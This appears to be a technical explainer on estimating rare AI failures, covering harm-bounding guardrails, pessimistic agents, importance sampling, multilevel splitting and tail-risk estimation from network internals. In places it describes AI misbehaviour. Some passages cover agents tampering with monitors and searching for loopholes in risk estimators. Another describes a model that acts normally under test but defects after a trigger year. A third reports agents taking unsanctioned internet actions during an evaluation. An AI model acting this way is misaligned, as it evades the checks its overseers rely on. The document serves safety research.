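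An agent's data are not independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the pessimistic imitator's test of plausibility, with the same parameter α, and estimate the probability of harm as the highest that any plausible theory gives. As with the imitator, if α is small enough, the true theory stays plausible with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time.

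The proof resembles a fact about gambling. In a fair game, a player has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 100. One divided by the true theory's weight behaves like the player's money, because on average it doesn't increase as data arrive. The true theory's weight therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its initial value.

The guarantee requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one, exact calculation of the weights, and information about what counts as harm. It can also require great caution. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in 1,000 and δ is 1%, α must be below their product, one in 100,000. The plausible set can then contain about 100,000 theories, and any one of them can block an action.

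That caution can also help the guardrail prevent tampering with the monitoring system. Suppose one theory specifies when harm has occurred and another predicts when the monitor will record harm. Their predictions match as long as the monitor works, so no amount of ordinary data can separate them. A small enough α keeps both in the plausible set. If the first theory counts tampering with the monitor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

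### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's average payout depends on ten yes-or-no features and on a hidden list of which features pay. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the highest-paying arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

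The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails:

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true probabilities | Almost no explosions with a strict limit, many with a limit of 10% per step |
| Averages over theories | No explosions with a strict limit; with looser limits, frequent explosions and generally less reward than the guardrail that knows the truth |
| Highest plausible estimate, α near 0 | Few explosions, but it blocks almost everything and earns little |
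| Highest plausible estimate, α near 1 | Rarely blocks anything, so explosions are frequent |
| Highest plausible estimate, α in between | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Rule for independent data | About as cautious as α near 0 |

A loose limit on the risk of each step is unsafe even with perfect knowledge, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion overall.

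The useful settings had no guarantee, because each list starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. The estimates were too high more often than the theorem guaranteed, but with a large α this was mainly true of fairly safe actions. For actions that really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low, which an evaluation that counted only how often the bound held would have missed.

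### Planning against the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses the worst case to choose a plan rather than to check one. The agent ranks its world models by weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward among those models is highest. With β = 0.95, it ignores only the least plausible models, which together hold less than 5% of the weight.

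An agent like this avoids experiments, so it has a mentor, usually a person, who can act in its place. At each step, the agent randomly draws a model of the world and of the mentor, and uses it to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if that estimate exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own performance by a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero.

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as the first permanent loss of a customer's data. Call such an event E. Cohen and Hutter construct a twin of the true world model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. (Unlike the twins in the section on trusted behaviour, which made an imitator dangerous, this one makes the agent careful.) No data observed before E can distinguish the two models. If β is high enough to keep the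 twin in the set, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers.

The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the true model's initial weight and c is the twin's weight divided by the true model's. If both are 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.999999%. If the mentor acts alone for long enough at the start to raise w to one half, a β of 99.9995% is enough. Simple events have a higher c, so the agent avoids them at lower values of β.

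The company doesn't have to describe E or even think of it, whereas the guardrail needs information about harm. But the theorem also applies to good events. The first successful migration to a new engine is as unprecedented as the first data loss, so a very pessimistic agent would leave both to the mentor.

The agent can still outperform its mentor in familiar matters. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time. In general, its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. These results also assume that the agent's set of models includes the true world model, and they don't show how long this takes. The agent can be computed only with very simple models. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments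 in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

### What selection does to a guardrail

Suppose an agent can choose among 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail passes every safe plan and passes each harmful one with probability 0.01, independently of the others. On average, 9,900 safe plans and one harmful plan pass. If the agent picks at random from the plans that pass, it picks a harmful one about once in 10,000 times.

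Now suppose the agent's proxy ranks the harmful plans first, perhaps because they save time by skipping backups. The agent runs the highest-ranked plan that passes. It gets a harmful one if any of the 100 slips through, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The guardrail is the same in both cases, but the risk is more than 6,000 times higher. If the agent considers only some of the plans, drawn at random, the risk falls in between:

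| Plans considered | Chance of running a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

To bring the last figure down to 1%, the guardrail would have to pass only one in every 10,000 harmful plans. A second check with the same error rate would achieve that rate if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Alternatively, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 that chose among the passing plans would run a harmful one about 1% of the time.

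The result also depends on how the guardrail's errors are correlated. Suppose the guardrail has a 1% chance of being broken, in which case it passes all 100 harmful plans, and otherwise it passes none. Each harmful plan still passes with probability 0.01, and a randomly chosen passing plan is still harmful with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. But the optimiser gets a harmful plan only 1% of the time, because if the guardrail works, searching through more plans will not find a harmful one that passes. Testing random plans would therefore not distinguish a guardrail that fails 63% of the time under optimisation from one that fails 1% of the time.

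The bound for data that are not independent has errors of this second kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for all actions at once, in which case no amount of searching will find an action that violates it. This is an advantage over an estimate that is right only on average.

A neural network that approximates the bound would lose this advantage, since it would make separate mistakes about different plans. Bengio and colleagues list stopping an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator as an open problem. The GS AI seminars' announcement of a talk by Bengio, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, asks whether training the estimator could itself create loopholes that make harm look less likely. Such loopholes are also hard to check for. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, says researchers do not know how to efficiently evaluate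 how well one leading type of approximation matches its target.

### The cost of caution

Suppose a third model of the rebuild, with a weight of one in a million, puts the probability of data loss at one half, while all the other models put it at one in a million. The average is 1.5 in a million. If data loss does 10 million units of damage, the rebuild is worth 100 − 15 = 85 units, which beats the archive plan's 50. A guardrail that includes the third model in its plausible set uses that model's 50% estimate and blocks the rebuild, which leaves the company 35 units worse off on average.

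However, the weight of one in a million is itself an estimate of a small probability. If it should have been one in 10,000, the average risk is about 51 in a million and the rebuild is worth about −410 units. Averaging makes better use of the weights if they are right, but using the highest plausible estimate is safer if they may be wrong by large factors. An agent that searches for the plan with the lowest average risk will also tend to find plans for which the models that predict a high risk have too little weight.

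Simpler guardrails already have costs in practice. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested agents whose actions had to pass a check by a language model that predicted their consequences. The table shows scores without and with the check:

| Agent's model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Household tasks confirmed as done safely |
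|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check made all four agents safer on digital tasks but clearly helped only one on household tasks. It also increased token use about sixfold on digital tasks and threefold on household ones. The predictors could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many risky cases. Some of the safety gains remained when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making an agent reconsider. These guardrails used a single model's forecast, so the results don't test the Bayesian bounds.

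An agent that can ask for help loses less from blocking safe actions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks unless the situation is close to one it has already asked about. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) aims to bring the total chance of catastrophe to zero, which is harder than bringing the average chance per step to zero. For example, if the risk at step t is 1/t, the average tends to zero but a catastrophe is still certain eventually. If nobody is available to ask, the agent may have to give up the benefits of acting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves that when every new situation is far from anything known, an agent that can only act or abstain has no safe way to find out which actions are worthwhile.

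Another way to avoid needless caution is to compare an action with doing nothing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds any output that would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) by more than a set amount. The guardrail then doesn't block an action because of harm that would probably happen anyway. But the log-odds rise by about 0.7 both when a risk goes from 1% to 2% and when it goes from one in a million to two in a million. The first increase adds 10,000 times as much expected harm, so the limit would have to depend on the stakes.

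The same work bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that hides harm. The bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours any of them, and the factor by which training can increase that share. The quantiliser's limit has the same form. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small if training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, but they have not measured either.

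### If the true model is missing

All the guarantees for the guardrail and the pessimistic agent assume that the true model is in the set. If it isn't, Bengio and colleagues explain that, for independent data, the weight moves to the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and the bound then applies to those theories. As the example of overruns showed, the theory that fits the data best may badly underestimate a harm that the data don't cover. The guarantees in the 2026 work hold relative to the predictions of an ideal Bayesian with the same data. Bengio and colleagues say it is a separate question whether those data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards.

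The formula from *Probing the Improbable* can cover this gap. Let A now mean that the set contains the true model and that the guardrail computes its bound correctly. If the guardrail approves an action with a bound of b, and the approval itself is no evidence that the bound has failed, then

P(harm) ≤ b + δ + P(harm | not A) P(not A)

If b is one in a million, δ is 0.001, and the last two probabilities are each 0.01, the limit is about 0.0011. Most of this comes from δ and almost none from b, so a stricter limit on b would block more actions without making the agent noticeably safer.

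However, approval can itself be evidence of failure if the agent searches for plans that pass. If a broken guardrail passes all 10,000 plans above, an agent that picks at random leaves a 1% risk of harm. If the agent's proxy ranks harmful plans first, P(harm | not A) is 1, and the last term rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The chance of harm given a flaw therefore depends on how the agent chooses, and an estimate based on unoptimised plans can be a hundred times too low.

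## Estimating rare outcomes from observed behaviour

Many of the calculations so far start from a base rate, such as how often an agent's plans destroy data when nothing has selected them. The most direct way to estimate a base rate is to run the agent many times and count the failures. Counting requires no model of the agent or the world, but it takes a very large number of runs when failures are rare.

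### What a clean record supports

If each trial fails independently with probability p, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were above 3/n, n trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 3/n also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95%.

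Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. The break-even risk for the database rebuild was five in a million, so the company would need about 600,000 test rebuilds without a failure. At one minute each, these would take one machine nearly 14 months. Measuring a rate takes more trials than bounding it. Estimating a rate p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p trials, or 100 million if p is one in a million.

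The bound applies to an agent the company chose before testing, not to one it picked from many because of its clean record. It also covers only the mix of situations in the test. AISI points out that a system trying to evade supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. If one job in 10,000 were such a case, 1,000 random tests would miss them all about 90% of the time.

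### Small rates over many steps

An agent may take thousands of steps in one task. If each step fails with probability one in 100,000, independently of the others, a task of 1,000 steps fails with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

For 100,000 steps, the probability is 63%.

For a given failure rate per step, the chance of at least one failure is close to its highest when steps fail independently. As with the n-fold limit, this chance cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each step, which is also 1% for 1,000 steps. If failures always came together, so that a task went wrong at every step or at none, the chance would be only one in 100,000.

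A greater danger is that the failure rate changes during the task. Long tasks can lead to situations that short tests never reach, and an agent may build on its own earlier mistakes. If the failure rate per step were one in 100,000 for the first 500 steps and one in 1,000 for the next 500, the task would fail about 40% of the time, but tests that stopped within the first 500 steps would measure only the lower rate.

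Testing whole tasks avoids the problem and takes no more steps. To support a failure rate of one task in a million, the company needs 3 million tasks without a failure, or 3 billion steps. Testing steps separately would also take 3 billion steps, because the company would have to support a failure rate of one in a billion per step.

### An interval from 122 agent runs

When failures are common, a small test can say more. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* gave counts from a cybersecurity evaluation of seven models. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that the testers had not sanctioned. That is 8.2% of runs, and the standard 95% interval for independent runs is 4.0% to 14.6%. All the actions came from two models, and one of these accounted for a single run:

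| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Total runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 | 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The overall figure therefore depends on how many runs each model had, and it also depends on the test conditions. The agents had open internet access, the developers' misuse filters were off, and the task was hard. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. None of the intervals applies to ordinary use, where these conditions differ.

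The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If the runs had come in groups of four that always behaved alike, 122 runs would carry about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval would be about twice as wide.

### Chance in the input and chance in the output

A language model can fail because it receives an unusual input or because it happens to choose an unusual output. (Most models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies.) The overall failure rate combines both:

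P(failure) = Σₓ P(x) × e(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of input x, and e(x) is the probability that the model fails when it receives x. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls e(x) the elicitation probability.

A failure rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt fails once in a million attempts, or that one prompt in a million fails every time and the others never do. Random testing cannot easily distinguish these cases, but they require different precautions. In the first case, someone who sends the same prompt 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure. In the second, someone who finds the bad prompt causes a failure on the first attempt.

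Estimates of "the probability of failure" can therefore measure different things. In Wu and Hilton's method, from the first section, the input is random and the output is the model's most likely next token. Other methods fix the input and sample random outputs. Jones and colleagues include both sources of randomness, because they measure e(x) for each of many random inputs.

### Importance sampling

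Importance sampling makes the failure more common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Imagine that an agent loses data only if it skips the backup, skips the trial run and ignores a warning, and that it makes each of these choices with probability one in 100. The probability of losing data is then one in a million. The company builds an altered version of the agent that makes each choice half the time, and proceeds as follows:

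1. It runs the altered agent 1,000 times. About one run in eight, or 125 runs, loses the data.
2. It gives each of these runs a weight, which is the run's probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the altered one. Here the weight is 0.000001 / 0.125 = 0.000008.
3. It adds up the weights and divides by the number of runs. The result is 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or one in a million.

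The standard error is about 8% of the answer. Plain counting would need about 140 million runs to be as precise.

The method fails if one of the ways the failure can happen remains rare in the altered agent's runs. Suppose the original agent can also lose the data through a single mistyped command at the start, with probability four in a million, and the alteration does not change this probability. The true risk is then five in a million. In 99.6% of such experiments, none of the 1,000 runs includes the mistyped command, and the estimate is about one in a million, with the same small standard error as before. In the other 0.4%, one run includes it and has a weight of 1, so the estimate jumps to about one in 1,000. The method is still right on average, but almost every estimate is about a fifth of the true risk, and the rest are about 200 times too high.

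Long outputs make this worse, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If every ratio in one 1,000-token run is 1% higher than the corresponding ratio in another, the first run's weight is about 21,000 times larger.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered version automatically. For a fixed input, the method estimates the probability of an event over the model's possible outputs. It starts with a copy of the model and repeatedly adjusts it to raise a training signal related to the event, such as the probability of a particular word. A KL penalty limits the changes and becomes stronger when the outputs' weights become too uneven. After training, the method draws new outputs from the copy and weights them as in step 2.

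The researchers tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen word within 10 to 50 tokens, because the researchers could accurately estimate the true probability of such events in another way. For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while counting needed about 92 million. Even including the computation used for training, counting took about 950 times as much computation as the method.

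The advantage was much smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the method needed 11 times less computation than counting for an event with a probability of about four in a million. For an event with a probability of 0.7%, it needed about 150 times more computation than counting, because of the computation used to train the copy.

To make a word appear in these tests, the researchers could train directly on the probability of that word. "The agent destroys important data" has no equivalent training signal, since the agent could do this in many ways. Yang and colleagues suggest training on a necessary condition, such as issuing a delete command. This works only if every important way of destroying data meets that condition. They also acknowledge that it is impossible to tell from the weights of observed outputs whether the copy has missed other ways.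 Their results are good evidence that the method can measure very small probabilities, but weaker evidence that it can measure the risk of a real accident.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, replaces one very rare event with a series of moderately rare ones. Engineers have used it for more than two decades to estimate how often structures fail. It requires a score that shows how close each case comes to failure. For a failure that depends on the input, it works like this:

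1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and score the model's response to each.
2. Keep the 100 inputs with the highest scores. The lowest of these scores becomes the first threshold, which about 10% of inputs exceed.
3. Make small random changes to the 100 inputs to produce 900 new ones. Accept changes in a way that preserves the original proportions, and reject any that take the score below the threshold. The 1,000 inputs are now an approximate sample from the top 10%.
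4. Keep the 100 highest scores again. The new threshold marks the top 1%.

If the procedure sets five thresholds in this way and a tenth of the final sample fails outright, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 evaluations. The standard error would be about 23% of the estimate if the samples were independent. In practice it is larger, because the new inputs resemble the ones they came from.

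Splitting can miss a whole class of failures. Suppose one input in 10,000 has an odd format that causes failure a tenth of the time, which adds ten in a million to the failure rate. Suppose also that small changes never turn an ordinary input into that format. About 90% of the time, the first 1,000 inputs include no example of the format, and the later stages then cannot produce one. If ordinary inputs cause failure once in a million, the estimate in those cases will be about one in a million instead of 11 in a million.

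A misleading score causes similar trouble. If an agent's behaviour looks normal until the step that deletes the data, the highest early scores don't predict which runs will end badly. Estimates can be wrong even on an easy problem. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of splitting on a classifier of handwritten digits, whose true error rate under small image changes was about 0.40%. A conventional version estimated 0.96%, while a version with scores learned from examples of failures estimated 0.40%.

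*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting in a method called RARETRAP. The method needs only prompts and replies, unlike the estimators in the next section, which use a network's activations. It turns a list of random numbers into a 40-token prompt, using a separate language model's numerical representation of tokens, so a small change to the numbers gives a related prompt. The researchers studied extremely long replies and endless repetition, two failures that waste computing resources.

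For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the top tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the final sample, 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. The procedure used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%. (These two models also chose their replies partly at random, so their figures combine both kinds of chance. The open models in the study always gave the most likely reply.)

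Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with plain counting in four cases, and the averages of repeated runs agreed with the counts. They claim accuracy only within the range these comparisons cover. Splitting is most useful beyond that range, where nobody has checked it for these failures.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures in large-scale use from a small test that may not produce any. They measure the elicitation probability of each test query, look at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of queries grows, and extend the trend.

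To see how this works, imagine a test of 1,000 queries. The query at the top 1% has an elicitation probability of e⁻¹⁶, about one in 9 million, and the query at the top 0.1% has a probability of e⁻⁸, about one in 3,000. Going from the best of 100 queries to the best of 1,000 has halved the exponent. If every further tenfold increase also halves it, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
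|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |

Sampling one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would very probably produce no failures. Yet the forecast implies that 100,000 queries would include one whose replies fail about one time in seven.

The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, where a query's score is −ln(−ln e(x)). It assumes that, far enough into the tail, the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, a pattern called a Gumbel tail. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this, because the largest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns, including this one. But ten scores cannot show that the pattern continues at higher scores.

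If one query in 50,000 belonged to an unusual group that failed 90% of the time, a test of 1,000 queries would miss the group 98% of the time, and the line fitted to the other queries would contain no information about it. The assumption can also lead to overestimates, because the fitted line always predicts that the highest probability will eventually approach 100%, even if a safeguard keeps it lower.

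For their main tests, the researchers generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce a specific harmful text, which they could calculate directly. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for these misuse tests were that close. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of more than 3,000. An alternative method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and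 underestimated the truth 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made such an answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what an agent does in a real task.

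None of the forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries. The researchers expect the method to work at larger scales, since a forecast for billions of queries only extends the line further. This seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and in one application they found that overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. A larger set of queries is also more likely to include unusual groups that the test never sampled.

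### How much the assumed inputs matter

The forecasts also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. RARETRAP's results show how much this can matter. Eshra and colleagues built prompts from the token representations of different models, keeping the tested model and the definition of failure the same:

| Model and failure | First prompt distribution | Second prompt distribution | Ratio |
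|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B, long replies | 54.5% | 0.93% | 59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, repetition | 4.96% | 0.088% | 56 |
| Qwen3-14B, repetition | 0.041% | 0.61% | 1/15 |
| Qwen3-14B, long replies | 0.33% | 0.39% | 1/1.2 |

The choice of prompts can also change how models compare. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B repeated themselves at similar rates on one set of prompts (5.7% and 5.0%), but on another set Nemotron's rate was about seven times Qwen's (0.61% and 0.088%). All these prompts are artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are not estimates of how often failures occur in real use.

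SCARCE makes one assumption about the inputs explicit. It treats users as a mixture in which a fraction η are attackers trying to get prohibited replies and the rest are harmless. The probability of a prohibited reply on a given turn of a conversation is then approximately

η × P(prohibited reply | attacker)

If attackers succeed on 10% of turns, the overall failure rate is about one in 10,000 turns when one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and about one in 1,000 when one user in 100 is. This approximation ignores failures with harmless users, which make up a larger share of all failures as attackers become rarer. If one in 100,000 turns with harmless users failed, those turns would account for about half of all failures when one user in 10,000 was an attacker.

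Wang and colleagues report an average error of 2.6% against reference rates from recorded attacks, for values of η from 0.001 to 0.1. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the experiment cannot establish that the method is accurate to 2.6%. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the recorded attacks succeeded on 5% to 25% of turns and the overall event was rare only because the researchers multiplied by η. Someone with the same records could have counted the successes and multiplied by η. The method also has to be calibrated on labelled examples of the same kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues applied one attack style's calibration to another, the error was about 42%, and it fell to 2.9% after they recalibrated.

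SCARCE's mathematical guarantee only limits overestimates. With 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, provided that the estimate at each stage is not too high on average. An estimate of one in 10,000 therefore supports the claim that the true risk is at least one in 200,000. A company deciding whether an agent is safe needs a limit on how far the true risk can exceed the estimate.

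One such limit follows from the same argument as the quantiliser's. If no input is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the test. With 3 million clean trials and c = 50, the company could support an upper limit of 50 failures per million inputs in use. But c can be very large when someone is searching for failures. If an attacker finds a prompt that appears on average once in a billion test inputs and then sends nothing else, c is a billion, and the clean trials give no useful limit.

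## Estimating rare outcomes from a network's internal computation

The methods in the last section work only if a model fails, or comes close to failing, during testing. The talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that may never do so. The model checks every document it receives for clues to the current year. It behaves normally while the year seems to be earlier than 2032, and completely differently after that. Testers could put new dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model might find other details that don't fit and treat the articles as a test. It would then behave normally in every trial, however many the testers ran.

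Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, which hopes to estimate the probability of such a failure from the network itself. For each input, a network uses its weights to compute intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The check on the year must be somewhere in this computation. Someone who found it could estimate how often inputs would trigger it, even without an example of an input that does so.

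### Why an estimate need not be accurate

Developers reduce rare failures mostly by adversarial training. A red team searches for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour, and the developers train the model until those inputs no longer cause it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives three reasons why this may not be enough. Ordinary users may try inputs that the red team never considered, attackers may search harder than the red team did, and a capable model may deliberately behave well when it suspects it is in training.

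The proposal is to treat the red team's search as a random process that produces inputs, and to estimate the probability that it produces a catastrophic one. That probability can be above zero even if the team has never found one. A model that only pretends to be harmless will probably sometimes misjudge whether an input is a test.

Even a very rough estimate could be useful. Suppose a pretending model makes this mistake once in a trillion inputs, while a harmless model would take the same complicated action by accident with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. We could still tell the two models apart if the estimate was wrong by a factor of a billion in either direction.

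### The catastrophe detector

The method needs a detector that takes a proposed action and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The Alignment Research Center would try to build it from a weaker AI model that people trust. The weaker model could take more time over each action, question the stronger model about it, run its own experiments, and flag anything it did not understand.

Such a detector could still miss catastrophes. If it caught only one disguised catastrophe in a thousand, the estimate would be a thousand times too low, though still far above the estimate for a harmless model. But if the stronger model could identify actions that the detector would never recognise, it could choose only those, and the estimate would be zero.

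False alarms cause a different problem. If the detector wrongly flagged one input in a billion for any model, a model that showed signs of being harmful on one input in a trillion would look the same as a harmless one.

The center admits it does not know how to build a good enough detector. It has given this problem less attention than estimation because it thinks estimation is more likely to fail. That is reasonable for a research programme, but anyone who used the result would need both the detector and the estimate to be reliable.

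### Following a distribution through the layers

If the detector is also a neural network, the model and the detector together form one larger network that outputs 0 or 1. The layer-by-layer method starts with a probability distribution over inputs instead of a single input. It uses this to approximate the distribution of the first layer's activations, then uses that result to approximate the distribution for the second layer, and so on through the last layer. The estimate is the probability that the final distribution assigns to an output of 1.

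The simplest version, Gaussian propagation, approximates the activations at every layer by a normal distribution. At each layer, it picks the normal distribution whose means, variances and covariances match those of the layer's output, which minimises the KL divergence from the output's distribution to the approximation.

Suppose an artificial neuron's input follows the standard normal distribution, and the network then applies ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Gaussian propagation approximates the output with a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation, so it gets the average exactly right. But the true probability that the output exceeds 4 is about 1 in 32,000, while the approximation gives about 3.5 in ten billion, which is 90,000 times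 too low.

The next layer adds up the outputs of many neurons, and a sum of many weakly related quantities is closer to normally distributed, so the error there is usually much smaller. It is still worst in the tail, where it barely affects the KL divergence.

Another version describes activations as sums of features whose strengths vary independently. It has the same weakness, because a feature that indicates lethal actions would be almost useless for describing ordinary inputs. According to the center, a major open question is how to measure fit in a way that gives such features enough weight.

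### The presumption of independence

Suppose that the detector reports a catastrophe only if an action scores too high in 20 respects at once, and that a separate feature of the model produces each high score. If each feature is active on one input in 100, independently of the others, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

This calculation uses the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until one finds a reason to think otherwise. If one input in a million contains something that activates all 20 features, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 10³⁴.

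Such a shared cause is hard to detect from statistics on the features. It raises the rate at which each feature is active only from 1% to about 1.0001%. It raises the rate at which any two are active together by about 1% in relative terms, and measuring that reliably would take at least 100 million inputs. Simply counting catastrophes would work better here, because 3 million random inputs would probably include one, but counting would also fail if the shared cause occurred once in a trillion inputs.

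Independence is a good assumption when nothing has selected the thing being estimated. The center illustrates this with logical formulas made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which must hold. A random setting of the variables satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the independence estimate for 20 clauses is (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%. Averaged over randomly drawn formulas, the estimate is exactly right. But if "A" appears in all 20 clauses, every setting in which A is true satisfies the formula, so the true probability is at least 50%.

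Training selects a network's weights, so a trained network may contain many such shared causes. The layer-by-layer method is especially likely to miss them because it doesn't record how the network computed each activation. In one of the center's examples, the first layer applies a complicated yes-or-no function to the input, and the second layer applies the same function and checks that the answers match. They always match, but a method that treats them as two separate coin flips gives a match a probability of 0.5. The center therefore considers the layer-by-layer method fundamentally flawed, and hopes to model all the layers together so that estimates can account for repeated computations.

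### A test on small language models

Wu and Hilton compared this general approach with importance sampling on small language models with one, two or four layers. They generated eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and Spanish words, by drawing each token independently. They then estimated the probability that the model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next.

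For each kind of input, they picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain counting would nearly always have returned zero.

One of the two importance-sampling methods adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token tends to raise the target's score. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target score, so it can find combinations of tokens that together raise the score.

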